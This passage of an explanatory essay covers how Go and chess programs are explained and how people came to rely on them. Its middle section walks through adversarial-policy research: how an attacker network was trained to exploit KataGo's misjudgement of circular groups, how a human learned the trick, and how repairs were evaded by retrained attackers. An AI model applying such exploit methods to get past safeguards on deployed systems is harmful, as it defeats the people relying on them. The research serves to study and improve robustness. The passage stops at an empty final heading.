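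Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzle has in common with a second example of the same concept, in which White makes a quiet queen move and prepares to give up a pawn in front of its king. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from no correct answers out of four to two out of four, so AlphaZero's knowledge may have reached a human without anyone being able to put it into words. Human experts also know things they can't explain but apprentices can learn by watching. A course like this could make players stronger while leaving the program almost as opaque as before.

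### Explanations in words

Players would usually prefer an explanation in a sentence. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, use language models to produce one without looking inside the game program. A language model writes many yes-or-no tests for a chess position, such as whether the player to move is ahead in material. The method keeps the tests that are true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain why Stockfish rates one move above another, it picks tests that tend to be true after the better move and false after the worse one, and a language model puts them into words.

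A statement such as "Black has a pawn on d6" could easily be true after the good move and false after the bad one, yet have nothing to do with who is winning. Press and Golubev therefore check each explanation on new positions, including some where play began with the good move but a later mistake lost the advantage. If an explanation still holds after the mistake, it doesn't identify what gave the player the advantage.

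Language models did badly on this check when asked directly for an explanation. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1 per cent. The new method raised its score to 29.6 per cent, which was the best result of the eight models tested but still low. Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred the new one 59.9 per cent of the time. Given the margin of error, the true figure could be between 48.5 and 70.9 per cent, so they may have had no real preference. Press and Golubev report that the method also finds useful concepts in Go without further adjustment.

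These explanations describe why a move is good. Press and Golubev state that they don't test whether the program chose the move for that reason, but that may not matter to a player who only wants to improve.

A Go program's written commentary doesn't necessarily show why it chose a move. Researchers have built a language model called LoGos that recommends moves and explains them in words. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) evaluates a version of it on Go terms such as atari, a threat to capture on the next move. The paper warns that finding a concept in a model's activations doesn't mean the model can apply it properly in play. It also cites earlier work in which Go language models recommended a suitable move but gave an inaccurate explanation or misused a term. A strong player can spot a misused term more easily than an explanation that is true of the board but played no part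 in the choice. Testing whether an explanation played a part would take an experiment like the one with the ladder breaker.

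## Serious errors that winning records did not reveal

KataGo had a much more serious fault than Leela Zero's odd passing habit. Researchers found it by training a second program to beat KataGo and then looking at how that program won, without studying the inside of KataGo's network.

### An opponent that only had to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues started this second program, the attacker, with random weights. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it took the reply from KataGo's network instead of its own, so it searched for moves that beat this particular opponent. Each time it won often enough, the researchers gave it a harder opponent, moving through later KataGo networks and then giving the latest one more search per move.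 The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player.

The first version of the attacker won because KataGo passed too early. When KataGo played without search, it often passed because it seemed far ahead. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. The computer scoring rules treat every stone left on the board as alive, so a few stray stones in KataGo's territory cancelled its points there. The researchers added a hand-written rule that lets KataGo pass only when every remaining legal move is inside its own completely safe territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

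Wang and colleagues trained the attacker again, this time against KataGo with the passing rule, and it found a more serious weakness. Training the new attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo had. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting they estimate is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. With so few games, the true figure could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent, but even the lowest of these would mean the attacker wins more than half the time.

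The attacker beats KataGo, which beats every human in an even game, but the attacker was bad at Go. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, several ranks below GNU Go, and a novice on the research team beat it. Its network had about a million weights, while KataGo's had about 47 million.

### How KataGo loses

In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo played Black at 1,600 visits and estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 the attacker started a small white group that any player would consider dead. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones joined into a closed ring. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded the ring from outside. Until White's move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and the whole ring died.

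The usual defence is to capture the small group inside before the ring runs out of liberties. KataGo in effect treated that group as already dead and did not use a move to capture it. For most of the game, its value output typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the ring was captured. The attacker's estimates were less confident and changed much more gradually.

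More search reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games against an earlier version of the attacker, each showing KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo chose a wrong move in all ten at 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight at 500,000. After the attacker trained against more search, the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. The researchers then gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five. A search that stops before the capture depends on the network's value output, which rates the ring as safe.

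### A person learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the study, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine set up a small group for KataGo to surround, then surrounded KataGo's ring of stones and made its capture certain before KataGo defended. Pelrine also had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else, and also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a professional would beat any opponent virtually every time.

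In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two stones from KataGo in a three-game match. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points and the match 2–1. Shin had five hours per game and KataGo only 20 seconds per move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the value of the two stones at about 17 points and says Shin won the second game by protecting that lead and avoiding fights. Shin and Pelrine played different versions of KataGo with different settings, so we can't compare the handicaps directly. But Shin needed a head start to win by ordinary means, while Pelrine, who is not a professional, could give KataGo a head start and still win by using rings.

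Other Go programs have the same fault as KataGo. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, programs that even top professionals almost never beat. Human players have since used rings to beat both, as well as the closed commercial program FineArt.

### What is known of the cause

Wang and colleagues made pairs of boards that differed by only one or two stones, so that a ring of stones was closed on one board and had a gap on the other. The best move and the safety of every group were the same on both boards. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two boards very differently, so the closed ring caused their errors.

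The researchers then compared the activations for each pair and found them fairly similar up to layer 25. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out in a comparison of the old network with a later one that had trained on rings. They did not stand out in a control pair where the ring was already broken on both boards.

This narrows down where to look but is far from an explanation. Differences between the old and retrained networks had begun to grow several layers earlier, and Wang and colleagues say that the channels in layer 26 "may not be the root cause". They did no activation patching, so it isn't clear whether these channels change the evaluation, and they don't know what the channels calculate.

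Wu has suggested that information about liberties may travel around the ring from point to point, and that the network can't detect when it has returned to its starting place. The network would then count the same liberties repeatedly, so a ring with four liberties might look as safe as a group with eight or twelve.

In an All Things Go podcast interview, published in edited form by Go Magic, Wu described a second shortcut that fails for rings. If the opponent holds two of the four points diagonally next to an eye, the eye is usually false, meaning that the opponent can eventually force the group to fill it. In a ring, two eyes that look false can both be real because the stones connect around the ring. Humans also get this wrong at first. But this mistake can't fully explain the attack, because it would make a living ring look dead, and the attack works only if a doomed ring looks safe.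 Wu says people are still not entirely sure why networks misjudge these groups.

### Three repairs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of fixing the problem in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had already begun using one of them, adding circular groups to the training. From December 2022, about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with such groups, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. Wu spent hours choosing these positions and adding contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties.

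The original attacker soon stopped winning, and it won none of 400 games against a May 2023 network using a moderate amount of search. But when Wang and colleagues continued the attacker's training against the repaired networks, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Retrained attackers also beat later networks, which had more than twice as much of the special training used for the repair.

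In another repair, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play.

They also replaced the usual network with a transformer, trained from scratch by self-play, in case the fault came from passing information only between neighbouring points. The transformer won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

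These results are for attackers trained against each repaired network, with the original KataGo included for comparison. The figure for the compute used to train the original KataGo's attacker is Tseng and colleagues' newer estimate.

| Target | Attacker's training cost, relative to target's | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 10% | 97% | — |
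| Added positions, May 2023 | 13% | 47% | — |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | 467% | — | 78% |

Each network faced a different attacker, so the rise from 47 to 75 per cent doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse. The transformer's result also needs care, because the transformer had far less training than KataGo and its attacker took more compute to train than it did. Still, it lost to an attacker that used circular groups, and it misjudged such groups even on an 11 by 11 board, where information has less distance to cover. The usual network design is therefore not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge these groups correctly.

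A mixed design did better in a narrower test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that adding transformer layers cut the share of games lost to the original attacker from 70.4 to 23.9 per cent, in 720 games that began with a ring on the board. Nobody retrained the attacker against the new network, although retrained attackers had defeated the other repairs.

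### Fixing an error that nobody can locate

The researchers could state exactly when KataGo should not pass, so they could write the rule against early passing in ordinary code, much like GNU Go's repair at K2. The rule stopped the trick completely.

Nobody can yet do this for circular groups. Developers can train the network on more examples and see whether its results improve, but good results on those examples don't show whether it has learned what a ring is or only how to handle similar rings. The nine-round experiment suggests the latter. Its attackers varied the ring's size, its location and the shape of the group inside it. People hardly notice these differences, and an amateur can defend against all the variants virtually every time. The final network beat all the attackers from earlier rounds but lost to new ones. One new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation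 used to train the final network, won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits.

The number of possible variants makes it hard to cover them all. Wu pointed out on the podcast that the result of a fight between groups can depend on their liberties, which liberties they share, the size of their eyes, any ko, and how many groups take part. Ten such features with three possibilities each would give 59,049 combinations. A person can often grasp the idea from a few examples and apply it to the rest, but the networks seem to need examples from across all these combinations.

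The repairs did make attacks harder. Some attackers that beat the nine-round network at 512 visits almost never won at 4,096, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. But the repair seems to have made the network worse at ordinary Go, since the original KataGo beat it in 66 per cent of games at equal visits. If researchers knew the mechanism, they could choose training positions that target it. They would also have a better way to tell when the repair was finished than waiting for the next attacker to fail.

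Training on circular groups doesn't protect against other errors. One attacker beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo seemed to be relying on capturing a stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made that illegal. The network has an input that marks such illegal moves, yet it still made the mistake. More search fixed this mistake much more easily than it fixed the mistakes with circular groups.

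### Where KataGo stands now

On the podcast, recorded by the host's estimate a year or two after the attack research, Wu said that the added examples mostly work and that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of circular positions it used to get wrong. But Wu called the underlying problem "still unsolved", because a large enough ring with the right combination of features will still fool the network.

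Neither attack study covers KataGo's newest networks. KataGo introduced a larger 28-block network type in May 2024, and its transformers joined the public training run only in August 2026. These transformers may resist attacks better than the one Tseng and colleagues built, because they are stronger and have trained for far longer. Testing them properly would require training a new attacker against them, since the old attackers' failure would show very little.

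### Positions with exact answers

Attackers look for the worst errors they can find. Comparing KataGo's moves with perfect play can also reveal errors, but this is possible only where someone has worked out the correct answer.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used 22 endgame problems by the mathematicians Berlekamp and Wolfe. In each, White plays first and wins by half a point if neither side makes a mistake. Most of the board is settled, and the remaining fights are small and separate. An exact solver calculates the value of a move in each area and plays the most valuable one, searching further when it can't rank two values directly. A person can therefore check the reason for the solver's choice, much as with GNU Go.

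At 100 visits, a strong KataGo network from 2023 found a winning move in 73.6 per cent of these problems. It chose correctly 98.3 per cent of the time on easier positions from later in such endgames. But a single mistake can lose the game by half a point, and when KataGo played these easier positions out against the solver, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8 per cent of them.

More search didn't reliably help. In some tests, the success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move with a small search and switched to a losing one with a larger search. In another, the only winning move was K1, and KataGo never settled on it even with more than 200,000 visits. It gave every move less than a 40 per cent chance of winning, although White could force a win. Husna and Müller think the network hasn't learned the relative values of moves in long corridors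 of open points, and that it often takes a simple capture that is worth slightly less.

Half a point is a tiny error for a human, and most players would do worse on these problems. KataGo made more basic errors in a position that Wang and colleagues built by hand. Black has several separate groups and wins by connecting them all, which captures a large white group. Each neighbouring pair can be connected in two ways, so whenever White blocks one, Black plays the other. A beginner could follow this rule, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 per cent of the time.

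Wu believes that 5 by 5 is about the largest board on which anyone has fully solved Go from an empty board. On 9 by 9, KataGo kept finding refutations of its own moves, so Wu trained a special network for several months to build a collection of openings. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the lines considered draws have stayed the same since the 2024 version, but evaluations of some other variations have changed a lot.

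### Igo Hatsuyōron 120

Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, is often called the hardest Go problem ever composed. It fills the whole board. The opponent could capture a central string of more than a dozen stones at any time, but capturing it too early loses a larger race between groups. People have spent years on the problem and written books about it.

According to the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, Go programs in 2019, including KataGo, almost completely failed to understand the problem. KataGo was already far stronger than the human analysts in ordinary games. Self-play games hardly ever include a string that can be captured but shouldn't be. Wu therefore trained KataGo for one more week, starting about 70 per cent of its games from the problem or variations of it, without giving it the moves people thought were best.

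By the end, KataGo had rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found, including a very strange one that appeared only in the last few days. It also found three new moves. Black won by three points in the best human line, but with the new moves KataGo's estimate changed to a win for White by one or two. Enthusiasts continued the training for months, and by early 2022 their main line was 205 moves long and ended with White ahead by one point. Nobody has proved that this is correct. Even after the special training, KataGo's estimates were badly wrong in a few variations, and in some it needed tens of thousands of visits to find the right move.

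KataGo originally failed because it had seen too few examples of the shape, not because this kind of network can't learn it. A week of training on the right games fixed most of the problem. Wu could train it this way because people already knew where it was failing, but nobody knew it also failed with circular groups until the attacker exposed the weakness.

### Do such positions matter in real games?

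A club player could reasonably object that these errors don't affect her. Circular groups are very uncommon in normal play, the endgame problems are compositions, and she will probably never see anything like problem 120. When she reviews ordinary games, the average quality of KataGo's play, which is excellent, matters much more than its worst mistake.

The fault's rarity also explains why the winning record didn't reveal it. Suppose one ordinary game in 10,000 contains a ring that KataGo misjudges, and KataGo loses all of those games. Its win rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, and about nine out of ten tests of 1,000 games would contain no such ring. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the fault before their study.

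Positions that rarely arise by chance can become common when an opponent tries to create them. Pelrine produced a ring in game after game, and anyone can learn to do the same. This matters a great deal to anyone who runs KataGo as an opponent on a public server, though little to a player who studies alone with it.

Some of the errors also came up in normal openings. The Flying Dagger is a long and complicated joseki in which one side must find unusual moves to avoid falling behind. KataGo didn't learn all of these moves from self-play, so its developers added a large collection of variations to the training. Professionals play this joseki, and Shin opened the second game against KataGo with it.

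## How players came to rely on programs they do not examine

Shin could open with the Flying Dagger because he had prepared with KataGo. In Lantz's *go lives*, an interview about the match, the American Go teacher Nate Morse explains that Shin had memorised the right replies from the program and played the whole corner fight perfectly. KataGo's search did not account for an opponent who had memorised the sequence.

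Professionals now train this way every day. They reproduce the program's moves instead of developing their own style, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, a summary of a February 2026 report in MIT Technology Review. The summary also says that Shin's moves match the program's more than 37 per cent of the time. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) gives the figure as 37.5 per cent, compared with an average of 28.5, and says Shin spends more than ten hours a day with Go programs.

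In a game where Shin plays 110 moves, the difference is about ten moves. We can't tell from the match rate how many of those moves Shin copied. Some moves, such as recapturing a stone, are obvious to everyone, and a player of Shin's strength finds many others without help. Shin also plays a different move from the program's choice more than six times in ten.

Professionals trust KataGo's judgement over their own without knowing how the program forms it. Several things led them to trust it, and none would have been enough alone.

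### A winning record and a free download

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After losing, Lee told reporters, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more," as quoted in Scientific American. The next year, an improved version won 60 online games in a row and then beat Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player, 3–0, according to 羊城晚报. A player who sees such a program make a strange move has good reason to think the move is better than her own, even before anyone explains it.

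The programs' record also affects how people play against them. 羊城晚报 notes that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent is almost certain that it has a reply ready and chooses a strategy accordingly. Players are rarely this sure that another person has a reply ready.

But DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, so players could admire its games without being able to analyze their own positions with it. The first strong neural-network program they could download, Leela, came out in February 2017, and Leela Zero followed later that year. Karlsson, an essayist who has written about AI's effect on Go, points out that professional play began to improve about 18 months after AlphaGo, around the time Leela Zero appeared. Programs like Lizzie then displayed the variations Leela Zero was analyzing. AlphaGo's victories made players want to learn from a program, but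 their play changed only when they could use one themselves.

### Answers are cheaper than reasons

KataGo shows its preferred move in seconds. If a player made 120 moves in a game and spent two seconds on the program's answer to each, she would need four minutes. If she spent ten minutes working out the reason for each answer, she would need 20 hours and would still not find a reason for some of them.

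The best players have the same difficulty. Matovic's *Article* (2026), a thread on a computer-chess forum, reproduces parts of the MIT Technology Review report. In the report, a professional says that learning from AI is less about thinking each move through than about developing an intuition. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University in South Korea, says top players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind the programs' moves.

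A human teacher who corrects a move usually gives a reason, though it may be wrong. Morse, who took up the game after the match with Lee but before the public had strong programs, remembers having to guess after a game which move had probably been bad, then trying another one next time. Morse says players below dan level are now far too confident that a move is right if KataGo also recommends it.

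Morse also describes a better way to use the program. The player starts with a theory, such as that a certain exchange will gain half a point, and plays it out on the screen. If KataGo's estimate drops by three points instead, she tries to work out why and adjusts the theory. Someone at Morse's level might once have had to travel to Asia to find enough strong players to answer such questions. The free answers help here because the player has a question before she looks. But forming a question takes effort, and the software shows the answer even if she hasn't done so.

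### Opponents who study the same moves

A professional who dislikes learning this way still has to play against people who do. Suppose two equally strong players each decide whether to spend their evenings memorising KataGo's openings, and that doing so wins five extra games in a hundred against someone who hasn't. These are a player's chances of winning:

| | Opponent doesn't memorise | Opponent memorises |
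|---|---|---|
| Player doesn't memorise | 50% | 45% |
| Player memorises | 55% | 50% |

Memorising is the better choice whatever the opponent does. If both players memorise, each again has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and they have wasted their time unless they also learned something useful.

The percentages are invented, but Lee Sedol has complained about this pressure. "Today, baduk is mostly about how closely you study AI," he says in The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, using the Korean name for Go. He thinks AI has turned the game into one with a predetermined answer, and he retired three years after his match with AlphaGo.

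Competition also favours memorising sequences over understanding them. A player can memorise a sequence before next week's tournament and benefit from it as long as the opponent follows it. Understanding why the sequence works may take years, and helps only when someone deviates from it.

### A single number

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) links the spread of similar openings to how programs give advice. Players increasingly judge moves by one measure, the probability of winning. Two human teachers might recommend different moves, one for a student who likes to take territory and the other for a student who likes to fight, but a program ranks both moves in a single list.

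According to *“2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026), Korean professionals use KataGo more than any other program in training, and the same program produces the win-rate graph that spectators see live on Baduk TV, a Korean Go channel. A viewer can see the graph drop before the commentator has found anything wrong with the move.

KataGo's estimate of the score made it even more useful. Players can't calculate a win rate during a game, but they count points all the time, so they can compare KataGo's estimate with their own. Morse thinks this is partly why players took to KataGo so readily.

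The estimate also makes tiny differences seem worth learning from. Morse describes mistakes of a tenth or a fifth of a point as nearly impossible for a human to control, yet KataGo's display ranks a move below the best one whether it loses 0.2 points or is a blunder. A student who treats the list as an answer sheet, which Morse calls the most toxic way to see Go, will correct moves that had nothing wrong with them.

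### Moves that look obvious afterwards

A Go teacher who helped run an online school during the pandemic noticed that some students were playing better games than their teachers ever could. In the most blatant cases, both players chose a Go program's top moves from beginning to end. The games were unrated and had no prizes. The teacher estimates that about half the students used a program during at least one game and that one in ten did so regularly.

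Several students confessed to cheating, mostly for mundane reasons. They had meant to play normally, got stuck on a difficult move, and looked at the program already running on their second monitor. Some didn't want to look incompetent in front of the other students. A few played only moves that, by the program's estimate, lost no more than a certain number of points. In important online tournaments, pointing a camera at each player stopped almost all the cheating, even though a determined cheat could easily have got round it.

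The teacher was most surprised that these students believed they were still in control. They felt that they were making the artistic decisions and improving, and that the program only helped them do what they could almost do already.

Hindsight may explain part of this. Once the program has shown a good move, the move often looks natural, and players easily conclude that they would have found it themselves. The teacher saw the same thing happen to people looking for cheats. They checked a suspicious game with their own program, came to accept its evaluation of the position, and decided that anyone would have played the suspect's moves.

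Recognising a good move is much easier than finding one, just as following a proof is easier than writing it. The teacher compares this to mathematics students who had memorised model solutions and could follow every step, but were lost in an exam with simple questions of an unfamiliar kind. A Go player who reviews her games with the program's answers showing never tests whether she can find the moves herself. She could do so by hiding the display and writing down a move and her reason for it before looking.

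These are one teacher's impressions and estimates, and nobody at the school measured whether the students improved. Asking a program for moves during a game is also different from reviewing the game later, which is allowed everywhere and may teach much more. But the account explains why reliance can grow without anyone deciding on it, since a player who feels that she has understood has no reason to look further.

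Accusations of cheating are hard to settle. In 2018 a referee disqualified a player in an online European team event partly because the moves resembled a program's, but the player's team won its appeal. CNN reported that China's national association investigated a scandal in professional Go for weeks and found no evidence of cheating. As players learn more from KataGo at home, playing like KataGo becomes weaker evidence of cheating.

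### How professional openings changed

The best evidence of how far professionals have followed the programs comes from how they play in the corners of the board, where most games begin. Choi and colleagues had records of almost 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the corner where play first developed, roughly the start of a joseki. They found 80,952 patterns in 52,507 games, then compared the years before and after Leela's release in February 2017.

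Before the release, the four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of play each year, and that share had hardly changed for well over a decade. Afterwards it rose to 37 per cent. The most popular pattern of the later period was almost never played before 2017 but soon made up 18.7 per cent of play. Patterns that professionals had taught and played for years went out of use.

Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

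H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If players use four patterns equally often, each share is 0.25 and H is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Then 1/H is 4, the number of patterns. In general, 1/H is the number of equally popular patterns that would produce the same concentration. In professional Go, H rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to a drop from about 200 equally popular patterns to about 20.

The study has no comparison group, because no group of professionals lacked access to the programs. But the old figures had been stable for so long, and changed so abruptly, that another cause is hard to imagine. Players also abandoned old favourites for sequences that hardly anyone had played, which also points to the programs.

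Choi and colleagues say the new patterns are better because they leave the two sides more evenly matched, as measured by a program's win rates. This measure is reasonable, given how much stronger the programs are than human players, but it means that players who copy the exchanges a program rates as even will score well when the same program rates their play.

### Why the best players changed most

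The ten most common patterns of 2021 made up 66.8 per cent of all the patterns played that year by the top tenth of professionals, and 52.6 per cent of those played by the bottom tenth. In 2003 the same ten patterns made up 4.02 and 2.48 per cent, but this comparison exaggerates the loss of variety, because those patterns were mostly unknown in 2003 and others were popular instead.

Choi and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to absorptive capacity, management researchers' term for the existing knowledge that lets someone make use of new knowledge. A program recommends a sequence without an explanation. A top professional can work out its purpose and knows how to continue afterwards, while a weaker one can't, and so adopts it less. This result would be unusual, because in other studies of AI at work, including an earlier one by some of the same researchers, AI has tended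 to help less skilled people most.

Their explanation is plausible, and it fits what Morse says about needing to bring your own questions. But the study measures which patterns players used, not what they understood. Top professionals may simply have better memories, as one contributor to the chess forum suggests, or more time and stronger computers for preparation. They may also meet well-prepared opponents more often, so an outdated opening puts them at a greater disadvantage. Another reason, according to Choi and colleagues, is that the best players have no human teacher better than they are, so a program offers them something they can't get elsewhere.

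The similarity between the two groups is also more striking than the difference. Even the bottom tenth of professionals now draw more than half their patterns from the ten most common. If adopting these patterns took a rare ability to absorb unexplained advice, we would expect the weaker group to lag much further behind. The MIT Technology Review report describes AI as narrowing the gap between players by helping everyone perfect their openings, and says it has been especially valuable to women, long underdogs in the game.

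Researchers could test directly whether professionals understand a popular sequence or have only memorised it. They could show players the sequence, have the opponent make an inferior move partway through, and see who finds the move that punishes it. If the best players had understood the sequence and the others had only memorised it, the difference between them should be larger in these positions than in positions no program had influenced.

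### Do players understand more?

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues asked whether professionals now make better moves. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021 and used a Go program to compare the win rate after each human move with the win rate after the program's choice. If the program's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 52 per cent, the player has lost three percentage points.

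By this standard, players' decisions had improved little for decades, then became clearly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more novel moves, those leading to positions not seen in earlier games, and these moves were good more often than before. The researchers suggest that the programs prompted players to break from traditional habits and explore.

A move counts as "novel" here if it is new to the records, even if a professional copied it from a program the day before. The quality measure has a similar weakness, because a copied move gets a top score from the program it came from. Neither result shows whether a player understood a move or only memorized it.

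TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who uses AI for practice, makes a stronger objection in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, arguing that the study's own data point to a minimal effect on human performance. All of the improvement comes before move 60, while players can still follow lines they have memorised. Play has not improved in the later fights that usually decide the game. If players had understood the program's moves, they should also play better in positions they hadn't prepared.

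Defenders of the programs can reply that the opening may be where the programs have the most to teach in a form people can use. Players may be able to learn whole-board judgement early in the game from examples, whereas a complicated fight depends on calculation, which no amount of reviewing makes much faster. In that case players could have learned a lot about openings without learning anything about fighting.

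It is also hard to play sixty moves from memory alone, because either player can leave a known sequence at any point. Morse says players used to complete these sequences, called joseki, but the programs taught them to look for the moment when a move elsewhere is worth more. Morse thinks that, apart from a few long sequences like the Flying Dagger, professionals now memorise principles more than exact moves. Strong players can also use a program thoughtfully. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, works through its alternatives on video and relates them to similar positions from experience.

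The average loss in win rate may hide some improvement later in the game. A mistake that loses two points can change the win rate by ten percentage points in an even position and by almost nothing when one side is far ahead. If better openings changed how often the middle of the game was close, the average loss would change too, even if players fought as well as before. Measuring mistakes in points would reduce this problem.

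Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on their opening patterns and more on the later stages, where preparation doesn't help. This makes the objection harder to dismiss, because we might expect players with more time to think to play those stages better even if AI had taught them nothing.

Results between humans can't show whether players have improved, because if everyone improves together, nobody wins more often. Players' own impressions vary. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that Lee Sedol recently called the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo one of heaven and earth, but Lee is long retired and may have been modest.

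Professionals clearly play the opening better than they used to, at least by the programs' evaluations. It isn't clear that they understand Go better. Testing this would require positions that players could not have prepared, like the new puzzles that chess researchers gave grandmasters after showing them AlphaZero's solutions to earlier ones.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The 2026 match looks at first like such a test. The Hankyung Media Group organised it for the tenth anniversary of Lee's match with AlphaGo. Before the first game, 이 reports, Shin said the match would be worthwhile if it could narrow the gap with AI. These were the terms:

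| | Shin (Black) | KataGo (White) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Two stones already on the board | First move, plus half a point |
| Time | Five hours, then 30 seconds per move | At most 20 seconds per move |
| During the opponent's turn | Free to think | No computing allowed |
| Equipment | None | Four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards |

The two sides had to play all three games, on 17, 19 and 21 July, whatever the score. Shin could resign only when at least 30 points behind or after losing a large group. Shin received 50 million won per game and another 50 million for each win, with a car worth about 100 million for winning twice.

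Shin chose the handicap. According to 이, Shin said that beating today's programs in an even game was impossible, that three stones would probably favour the human, and that two seemed worth trying. Estimates of the value of two stones range from about 17 to 18.5 points. 信報財經新聞 reports that Shin began the third game with a 99 per cent win rate.

That 99 per cent win rate describes what would happen if two players like KataGo took over the position, not Shin's own chance of winning. Morse says that FineArt, the commercial program, gives professionals the same two-stone handicap in casual online games and beats them about 90 per cent of the time.

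Shin lost the first game by resignation, and won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Assuming a starting lead of 18.5 points, Shin gave back 14 points in the second game and only seven in the third. Morse explains that Shin gave up some of those points deliberately to simplify the position, because a smaller lead in a quiet game is safer than a larger one in a complicated game.

Ordinary professionals have a 10 per cent chance against FineArt in casual games with one minute per move. If Shin had the same chance, two or more wins in three games would happen about 3 per cent of the time, so Shin's chance was probably higher. But Shin also had more time to think, with five hours to play. At even odds, two or more wins would happen half the time, so three games don't provide much evidence of how far above 10 per cent Shin's chance was.

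Time limits could matter a great deal. In Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Sedol recalls losing to a program with a two-stone handicap, then barely winning a game in which the program had 20 seconds per move and he had unlimited time. The organisers also left KataGo's handicap mode off, according to Morse. In this mode, KataGo plays as if it can search further than its opponent and sets harder problems. Next year, the sponsors may turn the mode on and let KataGo compute during Shin's turns.

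The match shows that the best human player, after years of study with programs, can hold a two-stone lead against KataGo under these conditions, but not that the study was the reason. Shin is exceptionally talented and might have managed it without AI, and there is no way to test how the best player of 2015 would have done on the same terms. A fairer comparison would need many games by players who had studied with programs for different amounts of time, and even then those who studied most might be the most talented.

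The games show a little of what Shin had learned. In the second game, Shin filled a corner with a prepared joseki, which left KataGo less room to catch up. That took memory and a good plan. Shin also survived the later fighting, which was new. Morse says that in commentaries on other games, Shin sometimes calls KataGo's recommended move an error and gives a different move as the correct one. A player who had only memorised moves couldn't do that, though someone would have to check how often Shin is right.

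The first game went wrong for Shin at KataGo's second stone, an unusual approach to a corner. Shin said afterwards that all the preparation had become useless within two moves. According to Morse, Shin thought KataGo was choosing moves to exploit a human opponent instead of the best moves, and so played too defensively. Shin was probably mistaken, because handicap mode was off. Morse can't explain the move either, and says KataGo should almost never play it.

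## When it is reasonable to rely on a program nobody fully understands

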